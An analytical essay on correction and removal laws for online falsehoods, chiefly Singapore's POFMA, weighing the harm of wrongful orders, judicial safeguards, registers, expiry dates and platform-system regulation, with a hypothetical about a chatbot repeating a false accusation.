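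Suppose first that Germany has a correction law like Singapore's and that it clearly covers chatbots, which Singapore's may not. The official in charge asks the chatbot about Brandl 20 times and has a 64% chance of seeing the claim at least once. If the claim does not appear, the official can use the company's logs to confirm the complaint.

The order must then specify where the notice goes. If the company attaches it to every answer about Brandl, all 300 people who ask before the election will read that a chatbot once falsely linked her to embezzlement, including 285 who would otherwise never have come across the accusation. Some will remember the accusation and forget the denial, so Brandl might well prefer no notice.

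If the company's software can recognise answers that contain the claim well enough to put the notice only on those, it can also withhold them. The accusation against Brandl came from software, which has no right to speak and no position to defend, so there is little point in showing voters a false answer with a correction underneath.

A correction order works much better for the 20 people who have already read the claim. If 14 of them were logged in and the company kept their conversations, it can send each of them the false statement with the true one. The other six used the chatbot without an account, so nobody can find them.

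A removal order does not help the first 20 voters, who have already read the answer. The company can delete it from 14 saved conversations, but a deletion without an explanation would not change their minds. The order does help the next 300 people if it takes the Munich form and forbids the company to repeat the claim. A filter that catches nine false answers in ten would reduce the expected number of new people who read the claim from 15 to one or two. The filter might miss the claim if someone asks in Turkish which councillors have criminal records, and it has no effect on another company's chatbot. If prosecutors charge Brandl with embezzlement a year later, the filter could also hide accurate news until someone changes the filter.

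The best order for Brandl would therefore both forbid the claim in future answers and require the company to write to the people who had received it.

The balance changes if the conviction is real and Brandl has persuaded a friendly official to call it false. A notice on the answer would let voters see both the claim and the denial, and a reporter could look for the judgment, whereas a filter would leave voters with a bland account of her council work. When a platform deletes a post, its author usually notices and can object, but a chatbot's answer has no such author. The company would gain little by fighting the order, and voters would have no reason to think anything was missing.

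## Which safeguards limit abuse, and what mistakes cost

People who defend correction laws often argue that a mistaken correction order does less harm than a mistaken removal, because the article stays up and readers can compare it with the official version. Shanmugam (2019), in *Second Reading Speech by Minister for Law, K Shanmugam*, told Singapore's parliament that this would encourage "a more honest and more open discussion". Five years later, two ministries repeated the argument to Goh and added that the courts had the final say on whether a direction was right. The Singapore Court of Appeal acknowledged in its 2021 judgment that "the Minister may, after all, be mistaken".

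Shanmugam also argued that POFMA narrowed the government's power. Under the Broadcasting Act, ministers could already have online material taken down even if it was true or only an opinion, and a publisher could challenge them only by judicial review. POFMA covers only false statements of fact, and if a publisher challenges an order, a judge decides afresh whether the statement is false. The comparison is fair, but parliament kept the older powers, so a minister who finds POFMA's conditions inconvenient can still use the broader law. In March 2026, the government listed the Broadcasting Act among its options against deepfakes.

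### What a wrong correction costs

A correction order makes people publish something they may believe is untrue. When The Online Citizen objected to this in court, it relied on a 1977 US Supreme Court decision. A Jehovah's Witness in New Hampshire had covered the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on his number plate, and the Supreme Court held that the state could not make him display it. The dissenting judges thought he could have added a bumper sticker saying that he disagreed.

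The Singapore judges preferred the dissent. They distinguished a British case in which bakers had refused to make a cake with the words "Support Gay Marriage". They reasoned that the bakers could not have put their disagreement on the cake. The judges focused on whether The Online Citizen could tell readers, as visibly as the notice itself, that it was challenging the direction. They did not decide whether Singapore's constitution protects a right not to speak.

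A notice on a publisher's own page easily passes this test. The newspaper notices of March 2026 fit it less well. The Online Citizen can reply on its website, but to reply beside a notice in The Straits Times, it would have to buy more space, and the newspaper would have to agree to sell it.

Corrections also damage reputations. Eugene Tan, the law professor, told Goh that someone who receives one direction after another will lose credibility. That is reasonable if the statements were false but unfair if they were true. Leong Mun Wai gave up the leadership of his party over a single direction.

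Wrongful corrections harm readers too, because a notice that makes people doubt a falsehood will also make some of them doubt a true statement. Clark and Lewandowsky's false deepfake warning on a genuine confession gives a rough estimate of this harm. In 2023, the warning eliminated about 30% of the video's effect (23.9 of 79.3 percentage points), measured against viewers who could not hear the confession. Removal would have eliminated the whole effect for anyone who had not yet watched. By this measure, one wrongful removal does about as much harm as three wrongful corrections. The 2024 experiment found a much smaller drop, which would make wrongful corrections even less harmful, though viewers may believe a minister more readily than a researcher's label.

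A correction order, though milder than removal, keeps an article readable only if its publisher accepts the notice. East Asia Forum and MalaysiaNow refused and had their whole sites blocked, which restricted more content than removing one article would have.

### Orders, errors and the cost of each error

The total harm that a government's mistakes cause under either power is

harm = N × e × c

where N is the number of orders, e is the share of them that are wrong, and c is the cost of each mistake. The table uses invented figures, with a wrongful removal costing 10 units and a wrongful correction costing 2.

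| Invented case | Orders | Share wrong | Mistakes | Cost of each | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removals | 100 | 10% | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Corrections, twice as many orders | 200 | 10% | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Corrections, ten times as many orders, issued less carefully | 1,000 | 15% | 150 | 2 | 300 |
| Corrections, twice as many orders, some sites blocked | 200 | 10% | 20 | 6 | 120 |

In this example, a wrongful removal does five times as much harm as a wrongful correction. If ministers issue twice as many corrections as they would removals, corrections do less than half the harm. If they issue ten times as many and take less care, corrections do three times the harm. Corrections do more harm overall once wrongful corrections outnumber wrongful removals by more than five to one.

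In the last row, 4% of the wrongly corrected publishers refuse to display the notice and have their websites blocked, at a further cost of 100 units each. That adds 4 units to the average cost of a mistake and makes corrections worse than removals, although 19 or 20 of the 20 publishers suffer only the notice. A few blocked websites can therefore outweigh many mild mistakes.

The five-to-one ratio is only an assumption. Abbas and colleagues' index of how severe each law's powers are gives one point for a correction power, two for removal, three for fines and five for prison. If a wrongful removal is also only twice as bad as a wrongful correction, the first two rows of the table are equal. But they chose those weights to compare laws, and the regional ranking did not change when they counted every power equally, so the weights don't measure the harm from mistakes.

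For Singapore, only N, the number of directions issued, is known. Judges have set aside half of one direction, but they have examined too few to establish e, the error rate. The formula also leaves out the harm from falsehoods that nobody corrects, so its result is zero for a government that issues no orders.

### Do governments use a mild power more often?

Singapore's history gives some support to the worry that governments use milder powers more readily in political arguments. Shanmugam told parliament that between 1996 and 2019 the government had used its takedown powers mostly against pornography, the solicitation of sex, and religiously offensive or extremist material. After it gained the milder power to order corrections, it issued 146 Correction Directions in under seven years, many of them over claims about its own conduct.

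Before POFMA, ministries answered false claims with press statements. In 2019 people alleged that the police had spared a student who filmed a woman in a university shower because his parents were influential. His father was in fact a driver and his mother a housewife, and Shanmugam used the case as an illustration for the bill. But Daniel Goh of the opposition Workers' Party argued in his speech *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Bill* that a police press statement had already dispelled the claim. A press statement doesn't reach everyone who saw the original post, as a notice beneath the post can. But it doesn't require anyone to publish anything, so a wrong one does much less harm.

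India is the best evidence that governments don't always use milder remedies more often. Its officials sent platforms about 298,000 web addresses for removal in five months. An Indian official has to complete an entry on a portal that outsiders can't see, while a minister in Singapore has to publicly identify the false statement and explain why it is considered false. How often a government uses a power probably depends more on how much work each order takes and who can see it than on how mild the remedy is.

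### Powers and courts in 409 laws and policies

Abbas and colleagues examined these powers across 409 laws, drafts and policies from 1995 to 2025. Officials or courts could require removal under 169 of them (41%) and corrections under 107 (26%), and 104 (25%) gave some body the power to decide whether information was true. Fines (287) and imprisonment (242) were more common than either remedy. The count includes drafts and lapsed measures, and only 282 of the 409 were known to be in force.

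The researchers also checked whether each text expressly provides for judicial review or an appeal. Among those that give a body the power to decide what is true, 68 of the 97 with clear information do so (70%), compared with 96 of the 240 without that power (40%). Lawmakers may add more protection when they give officials more discretion, or longer and more detailed laws may contain more provisions of every kind. General law may allow review even when a text doesn't mention it. An appeal clause gives little protection if judges can't safely rule against the government.

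Abbas and colleagues compared jurisdictions' rule-of-law scores on a World Bank index, where zero is roughly the world average. Jurisdictions with correction powers had a median score of −0.38, compared with 0.05 for those without them. The gap was similar for truth-deciding powers, but there was hardly any gap for removal powers, with medians of −0.16 and −0.13.

These figures compare different countries, not the same country before and after it passed a law, so they do not show that correction powers weaken the rule of law. A government that already dominates its courts may be more attracted to laws that let officials decide what is true. Correction powers usually come with that authority, while democracies with strong courts also pass removal laws, for example against intimate images and child abuse. That alone could produce a rule-of-law gap for correction powers but not for removal powers.

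The association between a jurisdiction's rule-of-law score and the strength of its powers is also weak. The correlation was −0.19, which means the two share less than 4% of their variation. Singapore, which has the best-known correction law, scores far above average on the rule of law.

The figures are more useful as a warning to countries that want to copy Singapore. The argument that courts can correct a minister's mistakes depends on having courts like Singapore's, and the typical government with a correction power faces weaker checks.

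### A judge before the order

The Workers' Party, whose members of parliament all voted against POFMA, wants the courts to approve each direction on substantive grounds. Its spokesman told Goh that this would create an "independent, unbiased and equitable process". According to The Edge Singapore, the reply at the time of the bill was that a judge could not always be available and that a court would be slower than a minister.

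The need for speed justified skipping a hearing in April 2020, when the health minister corrected a false COVID-19 count on the day it appeared. That justification was weak in March 2026, when Shanmugam took three weeks to act against The Online Citizen's commentary on his own answers to parliament. A contested hearing can take place within nine working days, so there was time for one. A judge, rather than the minister whom the article criticised, would then have made the decision. The judge might still have approved the direction, since the minister needs only one reasonable reading of the article to be false.

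If only the ministry appeared in court, approval could become a formality. It might be better for a correction to take effect at once and lapse after ten working days unless a judge confirms it after a hearing where both sides can appear. The COVID-19 correction would have gone up just as quickly. In the 2026 commentary case, the government would have had to defend its six statements in court even if the publisher had not sued.

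The case for requiring a hearing before a judge is strongest when the government wants to block a website. The government had MalaysiaNow blocked two days after the correction direction, before anyone outside the government had ruled on the article. Ministers have ordered five such blocks since 2019, so hearings would add little to the courts' workload.

Three nominated members of parliament, who are appointed rather than elected, proposed an independent council to monitor the law. Shanmugam rejected it as unnecessary bureaucracy, asked who would check the council, and said parliament, the courts and voters already held ministers to account. But the governing party then held 83% of the seats in parliament, according to New Mandala. Chong Ja Ian, the political scientist, told Goh he was "not necessarily talking about today". He worried that people with power may one day game the system, and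 said safeguards are easier to build in early.

### Proof and reasons

Singapore's courts put the burden of proof on the person who receives a direction. This mattered in the case of The Online Citizen's article on prison hangings. According to the Court of Appeal, the claim was called false on the basis that the minister and his officials knew how the prison service carried out executions. If the burden had been on the state, the government would have had to prove this before the publisher produced anything. The Online Citizen would probably still have lost, because a prison service can call witnesses and the site had none. But the government would have had to answer a claim about a closed institution with evidence that a judge could test.

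Clear reasons for a direction protect a speaker even if the speaker has the burden of proof. Three days before the first hearing in the Singapore Democratic Party's case, the manpower ministry offered a second interpretation of the party's sentence about lost jobs. The Court of Appeal later limited each direction to the statement it names, so the government can no longer defend a direction by making a late change of this kind.

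The nominated members also wanted directions to include an explanation of why a correction served the public interest. Shanmugam would not require detailed reasons, because the right amount of detail varies by case, and said a minister who gave too few risked a court challenge. But POFMA's special appeal does not cover the public-interest decision, so the recipient would have to bring a separate judicial review. A duty to give such reasons would have made the home affairs ministry publicly explain why it needed to correct an argument about its own minister's motives.

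Raman Kumar's video about quotas for women was restricted in India. One line naming the official who had complained and the law the video supposedly broke would have told him whom to challenge.

### A public register

India's government says that most takedowns concern fraud and abuse, while a digital rights group found that removals after a wave of protests were mostly political. If the home ministry published each notice sent through the Sahyog portal, leaving out personal details and abusive material, anyone could check these claims, as they can with Singapore's published directions.

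A register of formal orders omits cases that officials settle informally. In November 2024 Hazel Poa, an opposition member, asked why the government approached mainstream outlets to correct inaccurate information but gave other publishers no such chance before issuing a direction (MDDI, 2024). If she described the practice correctly, the register would include independent sites' mistakes but omit those that newspapers corrected when asked.

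The New Mandala article gives examples of informal pressure from before POFMA. In 2015 a minister said that national servicemen's contribution could not be measured in dollars and cents. After the public criticised her, CNA deleted its accurate reports of the remark. The author could see no reason for this except to spare her more criticism. A register of orders would not include that deletion. Capturing it would require a rule that officials also record their informal requests, which would be harder to enforce.

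### Narrower grounds

The Workers' Party objected to POFMA's definition of falsehood as well as its choice of decision-maker. In *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Bill*, Leon Perera pointed out that the law covers statements that are false *or* misleading. A minister could therefore object to accurate facts because of what the speaker had left out, even though people in political debates have always stressed the facts that help their side.

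Critics of the law also wanted to drop the ground that lets ministers act to protect public confidence in the government. In the New Mandala article, a media scholar complained that it applies even when the agency does not deserve the confidence it has or the falsehood is minor to the argument.

A dispute from April 2019 shows how wording can determine whether the law covers a criticism. Activists in Singapore need a permit for many public events, and the journalist Kirsten Han and others complained of inconsistency when a foreign video blogger held a gathering without one. The police called the allegations of double standards "untrue and baseless". Three weeks later, apparently referring to the same dispute, Shanmugam told parliament that calling two different sets of rules a double standard was an opinion, which the bill would not cover, but that implying the same rules governed both events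 would be a false statement of fact. His distinction is reasonable, but a critic writing a short post can easily imply that the rules were the same, and an offended agency will tend to read the post that way.

Without the public-confidence ground, ministers could have issued nearly all the COVID-19 corrections on public-health grounds. They would have struggled much more to justify directions about the attorney-general's reappointment or the minister's answers on the two soldiers, and might have issued an ordinary press statement instead. But a false accusation of corruption would also stay up without a notice. The minister could still deny it in public or sue for defamation, which would put the evidence before a judge.

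Human Rights Watch has criticised the breadth of Singapore's foreign interference law, which, according to Wong in *Singapore to Tighten Screws Again on Free Expression*, lets the home affairs minister order both the removal of content and the publication of messages written by the government. Keeping POFMA narrow would do little to prevent abuse if ministers could issue similar orders under a broader law.

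### Counter-notices and penalties for false complaints

In 2008, YouTube removed some of John McCain's campaign commercials after copyright complaints. He could object, but the waiting period used up much of the campaign. If the law had let YouTube restore the commercials at once and left the complainants to sue, he would have lost only a day or two. Some men have also used complaints to look for their former wives. To protect these women, platforms could withhold an uploader's name and address until somebody files a lawsuit.

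This would still help only people who object, and in copyright very few do. It also wouldn't help against an official order, because a platform can't overrule a ministry. In Singapore, the nearest equivalent is an application to the minister, who then reviews his or her own decision.

Penalties for false complaints deter people only if victims can enforce them. Diebold, the voting-machine maker, lost in court over its false copyright claim, but a blogger without a lawyer would rarely get to court. A fixed payment to the victim for each knowingly false notice would make such cases worth bringing. It would not have stopped the person who sent more than half of the image-search requests that Urban and colleagues sampled, if that person sincerely believed the requests were justified. The EU's Digital Services Act handles such senders better by requiring platforms, after a warning, to stop processing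 notices for a time from people who often send obviously unfounded ones.

Ministers face no comparable penalty. Shanmugam answered that "the electorate will have something to say" about a government that keeps getting it wrong. A more direct remedy would be to make the government publish a court's finding wherever the mistaken notice appeared, for at least as long. Under that rule, after the Singapore Democratic Party won part of its case, its readers would have seen a notice about the government's mistake for nearly 22 months.

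### Expiry dates

Laws against false information rarely expire unless they were written for an emergency. Of the 34 measures in the Abbas dataset that have ceased to apply, 16 were temporary responses to COVID-19. The Philippines' emergency law of March 2020 lapsed that June, and several bills to extend it did not pass. Uganda's 2022 offence of spreading false information had no expiry date and lasted until March 2026, when the Constitutional Court annulled the law because parliament had passed it without checking for a quorum. With a two-year limit, parliament would have had to vote again in 2024 to keep it.

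An expiry date can also apply to a single decision. Singapore's declarations against websites last up to two years. The government issued a declaration against The Online Citizen's pages in July 2023 and another in July 2025, according to MDDI. The limit meant that the government had to meet the conditions for a declaration again, though a single critical article can be enough to meet them.

Correction notices would also benefit from a time limit. If a direction lapsed after a year unless the minister renewed it with reasons, notices about forgotten rumours would come down, and the minister would have to reconsider any mistaken notice before extending it.

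### Duties on platforms' systems

Some people would rather avoid official rulings on truth and regulate how platforms work. The Digital Services Act, for example, makes the largest platforms assess the risks their services create, explain their decisions and open data to researchers. No minister or judge has to decide whether a particular post is false. This approach has spread quickly. Of the measures Abbas and colleagues found, 38% of those from before 2016 covered platforms, compared with 69% of those from 2023 to 2025.

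Platform-system laws have also done better in court. Judges in India and Mongolia struck down laws that relied on officials or prosecutors to decide what was false, but no court had invalidated any platform-system law in the dataset by the end of 2025. These laws can still meet political resistance. Australia's government withdrew its misinformation bill in November 2024, partly over fears for free expression, although the bill mainly placed duties on platforms.

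Mistakes under a systems law first affect companies that can afford to contest them. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million over deceptive verification practices and shortcomings in its advertising records and in researchers' access to data. X has challenged the decision in court. A mistaken fine like this would not falsely label any individual.

Platforms may still respond to such duties by deleting more lawful posts under their own rules, and the author would have no official order to challenge. The method is also slow, since the X decision came almost two years after the Commission opened its case. A systems law could have made YouTube explain why people searching for Singapore news kept finding fake videos about Lawrence Wong, and what it was doing to stop the channels from coming back. But it would not have given viewers a correction saying that he had not resigned.
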